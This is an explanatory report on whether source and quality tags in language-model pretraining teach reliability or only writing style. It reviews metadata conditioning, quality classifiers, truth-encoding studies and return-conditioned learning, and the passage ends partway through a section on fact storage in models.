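# Do provenance and quality tags in pretraining teach a language model reliability or only style?

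## What are provenance and quality tags, and what would it mean to learn reliability from them?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict how each document in a vast collection continues. Many of these documents are web pages. Usually the documents are unlabelled, so only their words distinguish an encyclopaedia article from a product review or a post on a conspiracy forum. Some developers tag each document with its origin or a grade for its quality.

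A provenance tag is a label that names a document's source, often by its web address, and a quality tag is a label that gives the document a score or grade. Pretraining a model to predict documents given their tags is called metadata conditioning. People believe a reference work more readily than an anonymous post, and the hope is that tags will help a model make similar distinctions. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained on bare text treats every document as an equivalent sample. Its example is Tim Cook of Apple, who appears online in both biographies and jokes that Tim doesn't cook any more.

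But a biography is a better source of facts than a joke, and the two are also written very differently. A model trained on thousands of pages with a Wikipedia tag may have learned that text with this tag tends to be true, or only that it is dry, avoids the first person and is divided under headings. Either lesson would help it predict the next page. This report uses "reliability" to mean how often a source's statements are true, and "style" to mean the surface features that anyone could identify from the text alone, such as tone, format, vocabulary and topic. The distinction matters because tags could be used to make models more truthful if they teach reliability, but only to make them sound like Wikipedia if they teach style.

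### One page, with and without a tag

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model so that the token that really came next gets a higher one. For a document x made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole is the product of these single predictions:

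p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The training penalty is −log p(x), which is large when the model gave the training text a low probability. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Korbak (2024) points out in a doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, that this objective rewards imitating whatever the training text contains, and Internet text contains many false claims.

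A tag c changes one thing. Every prediction now depends on c as well as on the preceding tokens, so the model learns p(x | c) in place of p(x). Take an invented page that consists of a single sentence. A model might receive it in any of these forms:

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Untagged | Canberra is the capital of Australia and the seat of its parliament. |
| With a web address | URL: en.wikipedia.org, then a blank line, then: Canberra is the capital of Australia and the seat of its parliament. |
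| With a quality token | A reserved token that stands for "good", then: Canberra is the capital of Australia and the seat of its parliament. |

The web address follows the template of Gao and colleagues, who used only the domain (en.wikipedia.org). It is made of ordinary tokens that also appear elsewhere in the training text. The quality token is a control token, a vocabulary item used only as a tag, which a user can later put in the prompt to request that kind of text. It follows the method of Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), who in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* put a "good" token before each sentence or line that scored at or above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. This method is called conditional training, the form of metadata conditioning in which the tag records a score.

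A quality tag can also be a number. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) took quality scores that ran roughly from 0 to 5, multiplied them by ten and dropped the decimals, so a page that scored 3.47 was tagged 34. They put the number between two special markers at the start of the text and left it out a tenth of the time.

Developers usually don't penalize the model for mispredicting the tag itself, so that it learns to use the tag without being trained to predict it. Gao and colleagues did this because training on the tag tokens had slightly hurt their results in early trials. They also left out the tags for the final 10% of pretraining, a stage called a cooldown, because a model trained only on tagged text does worse when a user's prompt has no tag. The tags still work after the cooldown. Putting one in a trained model's prompt to change what it writes is called conditional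 inference.

### From control codes to metadata strings

The modern history begins with CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model from Salesforce. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained it on 140 gigabytes of text in which every stretch began with a "control code" for its origin, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews, or one of 45 Reddit forums. The codes were meant to control the model's output, and they did. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider under the code Horror, and wrote a satisfied customer's four-star review under Reviews. A further code, for the number of stars, could change a review from praise to complaint.

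Part of CTRL's training text was labelled with full web addresses, which were the most flexible codes because users could make up new ones. The model was given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, and it wrote about George W. Bush when the address was dated 2007, Barack Obama when it was dated 2014 and Donald Trump when it was dated 2018. It had learned how the parts of an address relate to the text that follows.

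The printed samples also show that this had little to do with accuracy. Under the address dated September 2007, the model wrote a story in which Bush meets Tony Blair, who had left office that June. Under the Wikipedia code, it wrote a smooth encyclopaedic paragraph on anarchism that credits Pierre-Joseph Proudhon with an 1844 book called *The Poverty of Philosophy*. Karl Marx published that book in 1847 as an attack on Proudhon. These samples show that a tag can have a strong and precise effect on a text that still gets facts wrong, although two samples from a small, old model prove nothing about larger ones.

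Keskar and colleagues used CTRL to find which source codes best fit a given sentence, using p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c) with equal prior weight on every source. For the sentence "Global warming is a lie." the three best matches were Reddit's forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science. The science forum also came up for "Global warming is a real phenomenon." Removing the full stop from the first sentence took the conspiracy forum out of the top three. The team warned that CTRL does not distinguish true statements from false ones, since competing claims often appear in the same places, and cautioned against using its attributions as a measure of truth.

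Four years later, tags were being used to control harm rather than genre. Google's 2023 report on its model PaLM 2 described control tokens for toxicity, meaning rude or hateful language, and Korbak's thesis records that Google added them to only a fraction of the pretraining data, with good results. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) examined the report as part of a comparison of how developers document their data. They found that Google had identified toxic text with Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They did not find the threshold, or whether the classifier had scored sentences, paragraphs or whole pages, so outsiders cannot tell what a "toxic" token in PaLM 2 stood for.

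By 2026 tags had become part of the routine for at least one large production model. Step 3.5 Flash is a 196-billion-parameter open model from the Chinese company StepFun, pretrained on 17.2 trillion tokens. The StepFun team (2026), in *Step 3.5 Flash*, attached to each training example a readable string with fields such as content type (code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens the model had to predict the string as well as the text. With M for the string, the penalty in that phase splits into two parts:

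−log p(M, x) = −log p(M) − log p(x | M)

After that the team stopped training the model on the string and trained it only on the text, on the hypothesis that the model had by then learned to use the string and training could focus entirely on the text. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, never trained on the tag. StepFun's team says it uses tags for efficiency, because a string that identifies a document as a Chinese-language chemistry paper reduces the uncertainty about the words that follow. The team also graded its web pages for quality with six classifiers, but it used those grades to decide which pages to keep and which to sample more often, and it does not list quality among the string's fields.

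### What the common tags measure

Each tag described so far measures something other than factual accuracy, since no one checked the tagged documents for errors. How much a model could learn about reliability from a tag depends on how closely the property the tag measures correlates with accuracy.

A web domain measures the least. It groups pages by host, and pages on one host can vary a great deal. A news site can carry reporting, opinion and sponsored content, and a forum thread can contain both a correct answer and a confident wrong one. Fan and colleagues note that the domain usually correlates with a page's format and quality, while the rest of the address correlates with its topic. A domain is still a fair candidate for teaching reliability, since sources differ in how often they are right, but the model would have to learn how reliable each source is from the text because the address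 does not contain that information.

Quality scores look more promising, because "quality" seems to include being right. Most of these scores began as filters. The web is too large and too full of rubbish to train on whole, so developers score every page and keep the best. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small models, distinguishes two ways of building the scorer. One relies on a large language model's judgement, which works well but takes a lot of compute. The other uses fastText, a light classifier that goes by the words in a page. In the MiniCPM4 recipe, the classifier's examples of good text come from pages that a language model scored highly, educational materials, machine-written textbook prose, and collections of instructions and answers. One of these collections is ELI5, in which Reddit users explain things as if to a five-year-old.

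What such a classifier then measures is resemblance. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study that first circulated under the title *The Data-Quality Illusion*, work this out exactly. Their classifier learns from equal numbers of pages from a chosen reference set and from the ordinary web crawl, and has to tell the two apart. If it does so as well as possible, the score of a page x is

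s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of such a page in the reference set and p_crawl(x) its probability in the crawl. A page three times as probable in the reference set as in the crawl scores 0.75, whatever it asserts. A true page and a false page with the same ratio get the same score. Truth can affect the result only by a detour, if false pages are rarer in the reference set and also look different enough for the classifier to pick them out.

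The formula also implies, and the team's experiments confirmed, that a page can score highly by being close to the reference set or by being far from the ordinary web, and that the second route matters more than people had assumed. The researchers trained small models on ever narrower selections of top-scoring pages. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, generally rose. Yet for most reference sets the models eventually got worse at predicting the reference text itself, so the selected pages were becoming less like it. The team also built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on the top 1% of pages chosen by a classifier that used the same set as its reference reached 53.8%. The classifier helped by removing bad pages, including pages that resembled the weaker parts of the reference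 set.

That is useful, and it may well remove some falsehood along with the spam. But the study also found that classifier scores did not behave like a meaningful scale from clean to dirty text. On such a scale, training on cleaner text should often help even with dirtier text. The researchers saw roughly this pattern when they made text dirty by scrambling the word order of some documents, but not when they ranked text by classifier score. They conclude that the quality in question is "closely related to stylistic or domain similarity". *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that classifier-based filters may discard good text in dialect or colloquial language. If the same score is used as a tag, it may mark a correct explanation in dialect as bad text.

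The "educational value" score, which Fan and colleagues turned into tags, comes from the other family of scorers, those based on a language model's ratings. Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, graded 410,000 web pages from 0 to 5, and a much smaller model learned to reproduce the grades so that it could score a whole web corpus with little compute. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, keeps pages whose score rounds to 3 or more.

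*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the grader's instructions. A page earns points for touching on educational topics, suiting a school curriculum, resembling a textbook chapter and offering thorough insight. Three of the five steps mention writing style. Material too advanced for grade school counts against a page. The instructions don't tell the grader to check whether a page is correct, though it may mark down an error it notices.

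Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured how far these scores respond to style alone. They took 100,000 random web pages and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. Then they scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two classifiers from Nvidia.

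| Classifier | Mean score, original page | Mean score, Wikipedia style | Share of rewritten pages that pass at 3 after scoring 2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | about 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | about 5% |

According to the paper's abstract, about 7% of decisions are reversed for FineWeb-Edu. Some individual scores rose much more than the averages. A cheerful review of a cup of chocolate-and-rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76 when it became a section on the "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea". The new score rounds to 3, so the review would now count as educational under the rounding rule. A blog post that invites readers to answer a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A worksheet on binary code, which started at 4.17, hardly changed in score. In a second sample, with 20,000 pages from each of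 26 subject areas, the average score rose in every area.

The audit's rewrites were automatic and not perfectly faithful. In the tea review, the reviewer had left the "heaping" off a heaping teaspoon, and the rewrite turned this into a level one. Errors that small can hardly explain a gain of more than two points. But the averages are modest, and most pages stay on the same side of the threshold, so the scores don't measure style alone. They also depend on subject matter, and science pages score among the highest with or without a rewrite.

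Some of the error comes from the grader rather than the small model that copies it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students grade 100 pages using the same instructions as a Llama model, with three students grading each page. On average, the students' grades were 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked the pages whose scores changed most after the rewrite, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

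Toxicity scores are the simplest case. A toxicity classifier estimates how likely people are to find a passage offensive, and its builders don't claim that it measures accuracy. A courteous paragraph on the healing power of magnets will get a lower toxicity score than an accurate account of a politician's crimes that contains enough swearing. If a developer turns the score into a token for "good", the name may lead people to assume that the token marks good text in general and that a model given it will also be more accurate.

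Korbak's thesis has a formula that shows what to expect. A model trained on good and bad tokens approximates

p(x | good) ∝ p(x) · p(good | x)

which is the ordinary distribution of text, reweighted by how likely the scorer is to call each passage good. Suppose that two passages differ only in that one says Canberra and the other says Sydney, and that the scorer rates them equally. Then p(good | x) is the same for both, and the "good" token leaves the odds between them exactly where they were. This describes a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly. Real models fall short of that and may generalise in ways the formula does not cover, which is why the matter needs experiments.

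### Three claims about what transfers

People who say that a tag "transfers reliability" to a model can be making quite different claims, and evidence for one is often treated as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that text the model generates under the tag is more often true. A researcher can test this by comparing the accuracy of answers generated with and without the tag in the prompt. This is a claim about conditional inference, and it can hold even if the tags reflect only style. Suppose a collection has 500 encyclopaedic pages, 90% of them accurate, and 500 chatty pages, 60% of them accurate. If a grader who looks only at style tags the encyclopaedic pages, 90% of the tagged pages are accurate, compared with 75% of the whole collection. A model that imitates the tagged pages will probably be right more often than one that imitates everything, but the tag doesn't help distinguish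 an accurate encyclopaedic page from an inaccurate one.

A stronger claim is that the model internalises more from text with a trusted tag. To internalise a statement is to treat it as true when answering related questions later. For example, a model has internalised a sentence about a town's new mayor if it later names that person when asked who runs the town, with no tag in the prompt. The comparison is between facts the model met under one tag and similar facts it met under another. The generation claim could hold without this one if the model absorbed forum posts and encyclopaedia articles equally well and used the tag only to decide which voice to write in. A tag could also affect what the model internalises during training but have little effect in a prompt.

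The most demanding claim is that the effect, whichever sort it is, extends to subjects and styles where the tag never appeared in training. Suppose that a tag has only ever accompanied accurate geography in encyclopaedic prose. A model that has connected the tag with accuracy should also favour the accurate statement in a tagged, chatty message about medicine, whereas the tag gives a model that has connected it with encyclopaedic geography no reason to do so. Anyone who wants to steer a general-purpose assistant with tags needs this claim to be true, because users ask about everything, in every register, and nobody can tag in advance the kind of text that each answer will require.

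Reliability is also distinct from honesty. A model is honest when it says what it represents as true and admits what it does not know. If a source is reliable on a point where the model is ignorant, a model that copies the source's assured tone is less honest, whatever the source's record. Korbak's thesis leaves truthfulness and honesty among its open problems and suggests that progress may require training objectives that adapt a model to its own uncertainty. A score attached to a single text does not do this.

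### Telling truth from style

On ordinary web text the two explanations make nearly the same predictions, because careful writing and accurate content so often come together. Separating them takes text in which they come apart. The Canberra sentence is enough to show the design:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedic | Canberra is the capital of Australia and the seat of its parliament. | Sydney is the capital of Australia and the seat of its parliament. |
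| Chatty | lol no, the capital is Canberra, that's where parliament sits | lol no, the capital is Sydney, that's where parliament sits |

Style is the same across each row, and truth is the same down each column. If a tag has taught reliability, adding it should make the model more likely to answer Canberra, in the chatty row as well as the encyclopaedic one. If the tag has taught only style, adding it should make encyclopaedic wording more likely without affecting which city the model names.

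For generation, the test is whether the tag changes the ratio between the probabilities of a true sentence and a false one. Without the tag, the model might give the true encyclopaedic sentence four times the probability of the false one. If the ratio is still four with the tag, the tag hasn't strengthened the model's preference for the true sentence, even if both sentences have become much more probable. If the ratio rises to twelve, style cannot explain the change, since the two sentences have the same style. If the ratio rises in the encyclopaedic row but not in the chatty one, the model has tied accuracy to a style of writing, and the claim about reach fails. Many results fall between these cases, because a tag can teach the model something about both reliability and style.

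To test what a model internalises, a researcher needs made-up facts that occur nowhere else, written from a common template. A fact such as Canberra being the capital of Australia won't work, because it also appears in thousands of untagged places. The tags must be assigned at random so that the facts under one tag are no easier to remember than those under another. Topic counts as a surface feature here, so it has to stay fixed too. A tag that appears only on chemistry pages may have taught the model about chemistry rather than reliability.

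The same grid of facts and style applies to the scorers that produce the tags. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz changed the style of texts while keeping the facts nearly constant, and the scores rose. The converse experiment would put errors into well-written pages and check whether the scores fall. If a classifier scores pages by their resemblance to reference works, its scores would probably change very little, because a page that names Sydney as Australia's capital resembles a reference work as much as one that names Canberra.

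It is still reasonable to use style as a clue to reliability. In the invented collection above, a reader or model with no other information does well to prefer the encyclopaedic half. The clue fails when somebody writes falsehoods in good prose, which has become easy to do. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious actors could reformat web pages to get them past quality filters. If a developer also shows the model the quality scores, the same reformatting would give the page a better tag.

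## What does next-word prediction reward a model for learning from a tag?

Pretraining rewards only next-token prediction, so a tag can teach a model how reliable a source is only if reliability helps predict what the source writes next. Reliability does help, but usually less than the source's writing style does.

### An untagged model already guesses the source

Suppose that a corpus comes from several sources and that a model has learned it perfectly. On untagged text, the probability that the model gives to each possible next word is an average over the sources:

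p(next | context) = Σₛ p(next | context, s) · p(s | context)

"Next" is the word the model has to predict, "context" is everything before it, and Σₛ adds up the terms for every source s. The factor p(next | context, s) is how often source s would continue this context with that word. Its weight in the average is p(s | context), the probability that s wrote the text, given the context.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to a corpus of Wikipedia and Reddit. They point out that whoever writes the context controls the weights, so a few Reddit-like sentences in a prompt can put a model into a "Reddit mode". (Their own remedy is a control channel that the text cannot change.) A tag sets the weight of the named source to 1 and all the others to 0, regardless of the rest of the text.

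Without a tag, a model has to work out the source of a text and predict what that source would write. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) analyse prediction this way in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. A tag tells the model the source, which fits their finding with artificial grammars that tags lower the average loss only when they are also present at test time.

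### A worked example

Say that half of a corpus comes from source R, which writes formally and answers a certain question truly 95% of the time. The other half comes from source U, which writes casually and answers it truly 60% of the time. Everyone who gets it wrong gives the same wrong answer. If nothing in the context hints at the source, the model gives the true answer a probability of

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775

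With the tag for R in front, the probability is 0.95. Both answers appeared in the training data, and the tag changes how much weight the model gives each one without teaching it a new fact.

Tone has the same kind of effect. If the prompt sounds like U, so that the weight on R drops to 0.1, the probability of the true answer is only 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.635. The model is less likely to answer the same question correctly because of how someone phrased it.

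How much does training reward a model for using the tag here? With natural logarithms, the penalty −log p comes in units called nats. Doubling a word's probability saves about 0.69 nats. On R's documents, the tag saves on average

0.95 · ln(0.95 / 0.775) + 0.05 · ln(0.05 / 0.225) ≈ 0.12 nats

on the answer word. The tag gains where R is right and loses on the few documents where R is wrong, because it made the wrong answer less probable. The saving also depends on what the model could already tell from the document's opening, as the table shows for a source R that is equally accurate in every tone:

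| Opening of a document by R | Weight on R without the tag | Probability of the true answer without the tag | Average saving from the tag on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, like most of U's | 0.1 | 0.635 | 0.28 nats |
| No hint either way | 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.12 nats |
| Formal, like most of R's | 0.9 | 0.915 | 0.01 nats |

So style and tag can substitute for each other as evidence of the source. When a document from R is in R's usual style, the tag barely helps predict the answer. The tag helps most when the style is unusual for R, but such documents are necessarily rare, because a weight of 0.1 means that only one in ten documents with that opening is R's.

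Tags alone are not guaranteed to teach a model reliability. If the reliable source R is always formal and the unreliable source U is always casual, a model that links accuracy to R's tag and a model that links it to formal prose end training with the same loss. Which link a model learns depends on which is easier to learn.

### The ceiling on what a tag can save

Castillo and colleagues also prove a general limit. However good the model, a tag can lower the average penalty on a text by at most the mutual information between the two:

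I(text; tag | context) = H(text | context) − H(text | context, tag)

The H terms are entropies. H(text | context) is the lowest average penalty any model could reach by reading the context alone, and H(text | context, tag) is the lowest it could reach by reading both the context and the tag. The difference is zero if the tag adds no information about the text beyond what is already in the context. Castillo and colleagues also show that this difference is a sum over words, where each word contributes the information the tag still adds about it once the model has read all the earlier words.

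A tag can't save more than the uncertainty about the tag itself. With two equally common sources, that limit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, for a document of any length. Multiplying a per-word saving by the number of words can therefore overstate how much the tag saves on style compared with the answer. If R's formal manner let the tag save 0.02 nats on each of 300 style-bearing words, the total would be 6 nats, fifty times the saving on the answer. But at that rate the tag would reach the limit after about 35 words, and by then the model could identify the source from the text. A saving of 6 nats is possible only with at least 400 or so equally common sources, a number that web addresses can easily distinguish.

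Style still accounts for most of the reward in the two-source case. If the answer is the first word of R's document, it accounts for 0.12 of the available 0.69 nats, about a sixth, and the other features that identify R account for the rest. If the answer comes at the end of a long formal page, it accounts for almost none of the reward.

These proportions are not fixed. The loss rewards learning any feature that separates the sources, including whether their content is true. Documents usually contain many words that reflect their style and few that answer a disputed question, but the source of a list of 300 disputed answers could be identified by the list's accuracy. If the sources differed only in accuracy, and not in style or topic, all of the reduction in loss from the tag would come from learning how accurate each source is.

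### What the loss leaves out

If the model never stored a fact, such as the year a small bridge opened, 100 years might seem equally likely. Even if the model has learned that R is right 95% of the time, it still doesn't know which year R would give. It therefore gives each year a probability of 1% under R's tag, the same as under U's tag or no tag.

The tag does change the wording. R's pages state dates flatly, so a model prompted with R's tag will state a date flatly, and it will be wrong 99 times in 100. If R's writers sometimes admit that they don't know, the model can copy how often they do so and on which kinds of question, but that pattern depends on what the writers knew. Nothing in the loss would match these admissions to the gaps in the model's own knowledge, which is what honesty requires.

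A model learns from a tag what the source tends to say. The penalty doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so every reduction in the penalty in the worked example would be the same if the true and false answers were swapped.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether the training objective favours truth when correct and incorrect text are equally common, by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Each model was scored on the share of probability it gave the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50%.

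When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59.0% of pairs, while smaller models showed no preference. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, models of every size preferred the correct solution in only 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs. About half of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. When the consistent errors outnumbered the correct solutions by three to two, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs.

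Consistency doesn't explain everything, since one false rule of a different design did lose ground to the truth. The corpora were also narrow. The main result still matters for tags, because a website devoted to one coherent false theory is at least as predictable as a careful encyclopaedia. Next-word prediction therefore rewards a model just as much for learning what the website's tag stands for.

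### Why a model might group truthful sources together

In the account so far, the model learns about each source separately. It could learn R's record on geography and still have no basis for predicting that R is right about medicine. To apply what it has learned about R's reliability on one subject to another, it needs something that connects R with other sources whose record on medicine is in its training data.

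*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model can represent truthful sources together as one "persona". It treats Internet text as the work of many "agents", such as a health agency or a conspiracy site. Agents that tend to be truthful share features, which might be formality or agreement on certain facts, and the model can use these features to group them. When the context suggests the truthful persona, the model continues truthfully, even on a subject it hasn't seen that particular agent write about.

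One test of the idea used Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A simple classifier, given the model's internal state after it had read only the question, could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. Further training on truthful answers to 80% of the questions raised the share of truthful answers on the remaining, factually unrelated questions from 39.0% to 74.4% as scored by an automatic judge, and from 31.7% to 58.0% as scored by the researchers. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not produce a similar gain, so practice at answering questions wasn't the cause.

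Learning to answer "no" more often could explain part of what looks like a general switch for truthfulness. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error.

Their experiment with artificial arithmetic bears more directly on tags. Each training equation began with a token naming the agent who produced it, which is effectively a provenance tag. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. An agent called G appeared with three operators and nearly always used the true meaning. The researchers then tested how the model completed G's equations with a fourth operator, which it had never seen G use.

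The model's answer for G's tag on the fourth operator depended on the other agents in the corpus. When some of them were truthful on all four operators, the model gave the truthful answer. When each of the fully observed agents was truthful on only two operators, the model gave the untruthful answer, because the agent whose record most resembled G's was untruthful on the fourth. A tag can therefore affect a model's answers on a subject where the tag never appeared, but only if other sources in the corpus link that subject to those where it did.

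The equations did not differ in style, so the model must have grouped the agents by what they asserted. The researchers had chosen the "true" readings at random, so it detected agreement between agents. Untruthful agents who agreed with each other formed a persona in the same way. On the real web, grouping sources by agreement would separate truth from falsehood to the extent that accurate sources agree while inaccurate ones are wrong in different ways. It would work badly where many sources share the same error.

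Joshi and colleagues also examined the model's internal state before it answered. Whichever agent's token came first, simple classifiers could usually recover both the truthful and the untruthful answer from that state, far more often than the answer to an unrelated operation. The agent's token apparently selected between two answers that the model had already computed. If larger models work like this, a tag can make a model's answers truer without adding to its knowledge.

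### Truth without style

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy corpus to test whether a model would learn to tell truth from falsehood if writing style gave it no help. Each example has four tokens, a subject and its attribute followed by another subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In a proportion ρ of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random, with no other difference between the two kinds.

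A model that has memorised the correct attributes can use the first pair to judge whether to expect a correct attribute in the second. If there are very many possible attributes, this saves

H(ρ) = −ρ · ln ρ − (1 − ρ) · ln(1 − ρ)

nats on the last token. That is the entropy of the hidden true-or-false label, the same sort of ceiling that applies to a tag. It is highest, at 0.69 nats, when half the examples are true, and only about 0.06 nats at the 99% used in the main experiment.

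Even that small reward was enough for a one-layer model to learn to distinguish true examples from false ones. The model memorised the attributes within the first 1,000 batches of training, and at that stage it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false first one. After roughly 7,500 batches, it abruptly became less confident in the correct attribute after a falsehood. At the same point, a weighted sum of its internal activations began to separate true examples from false ones, which researchers call a linear encoding of truth.

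The model checks a statement against memory by combining the attribute it has stored for the subject with the attribute in the text. If they match, they largely cancel out and leave a small remainder. The network then rescales its activations to a fixed size, so a small remainder makes everything else larger, including the signal for the next answer. The prediction is therefore sharper after a true statement. When every training example was true, the fully trained model developed no such encoding of truth, since it would not have improved the model's predictions.

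A model can thus judge a document's reliability, whatever its style, by checking its claims against what the model has memorised. The larger Llama-3-8B behaves as if it does something similar. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on sentences about which languages people speak. The probability it assigned to the correct ending of a sentence was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting its internal state along the direction from false to true tended to raise that probability again.

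All this helps in training only if falsehoods cluster in documents, and the evidence for that is thin. In a corpus of 2,913 news articles with a label on every event, two events from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this kind record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly denies two rumours would count as a cluster of falsehoods.

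Truth encodings also appear to depend heavily on surface form. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took statements that ten models could separate into true and false, then added typos, inverted the word order, or translated them into French or Spanish, without changing what they asserted. On the simplest dataset, Llama 3.1 8B started with a score of at least 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the separation grew steadily worse as the statements looked less like ordinary training text. The researchers had retrained their classifiers on the altered statements, so the decline can't be explained by classifiers having seen only clean text. The decline appeared even for questions that the model answered correctly.

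Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models mistake style for truth. If a model judges a statement by comparing it with a stored fact, a misspelt or oddly ordered statement may fail to retrieve that fact. Either way, a developer can't count on a model's ability to tell true statements from false ones to carry over to unfamiliar styles, and a tag that relies on this ability would have the same weakness.

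### Documents that happened to be right

If a source tag is such a weak guide to accuracy, a developer might instead check each document and tag the correct ones "true". Research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take, shows a flaw in this plan. One popular shortcut in that field applies conditional training to actions instead of text. Developers train a model on records of past attempts, each labelled with the reward it earned, and then ask the model for the actions that go with a high reward.

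Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, wrote out what such a model learns:

p(action | situation, outcome) = p(action | situation) · p(outcome | situation, action) / p(outcome | situation)

Like Korbak's formula for the "good" token, this reweights past behaviour, here by how often each action led to the outcome. An action that nearly everyone tried can therefore rank high because of a few lucky successes. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, a good action succeeds 95% of the time but makes up only 5% of past attempts. A poor action succeeds 5% of the time and makes up the other 95%. Each accounts for half of all successes, so a model asked for a success will choose the poor action half the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues could guarantee good results only where actions almost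 completely determine outcomes and the desired outcome is common enough in the data.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a starker case. One option always earns a reward of 1. A gamble earns 1 half the time, but its average reward is −2.5. If the records contain both options equally often, a third of the attempts that earned 1 were gambles. A model asked to earn 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages a reward of −0.17. More data does not help, because losing gambles never appear among the examples that earned 1.

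A tagged document can also be correct by luck. Suppose that 5% of the posts on a forum come from people who look things up and are right 95% of the time, and that the rest come from people who guess and are right 5% of the time. If a fact-checker tags every correct post, half of the tagged posts are guesses. This does no harm when the model has stored the relevant fact, because the tag has only appeared with correct answers. When the model hasn't stored the fact, it can't supply the correct answer, but it has learned that tagged posts always give a definite one, since a post that says "I don't know" is never tagged. A tag for correctness could therefore train a model to stop admitting ignorance.

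Even the careful posts cause a version of the problem, because their writers got the answers right by looking them up. A model that hasn't stored an answer can imitate the post but not the research, so it can predict a well-founded answer no better than a lucky guess.

Paster and colleagues suggest labelling each attempt with the average reward of its group instead of its own reward. The groups must depend on what the actor did, not on chance. With this change, their model earned the full 1.0 in the gambling task, where the ordinary method earned about zero. It also did better in Connect Four against a partly random opponent and in the puzzle game 2048.

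The equivalent for documents is to tag each one with its source's overall record. A post that a guesser got right by luck would then be tagged "5%", and asking the model for "95%" would make it imitate only the careful writers. A tag that only names the source can have the same effect if the model learns each source's record. However, the tag no longer separates a source's correct statements from its errors, so one in twenty of the posts tagged "95%" is wrong.

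## Does labelling text by source improve what a model knows?

Models pretrained on tagged text do slightly better on general tests than models pretrained on the same amount of untagged text, even when the test questions have no tags. The theory so far doesn't predict this, because a tag that only identifies the source of the text after it should stop helping when it is removed. Researchers have offered two explanations, and only one involves the model learning that some sources are better than others.

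### Facts about invented people

The claim that tags improve a model's knowledge comes from an experiment with biographies. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people to test how many facts a model can store. A program gave each person a random date of birth, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and wrote these up as a short paragraph. It had 50 sentence templates for each attribute, so a person could appear a thousand times with hardly any chance of the same paragraph appearing twice. Because the details are random, a model can give Anya Briar Forger's date of birth, 2 October 1996, only if it has memorised it.

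Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A person's details, excluding the name, come to about 47.6 bits. The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a network) when each person appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each person appeared 100 times.

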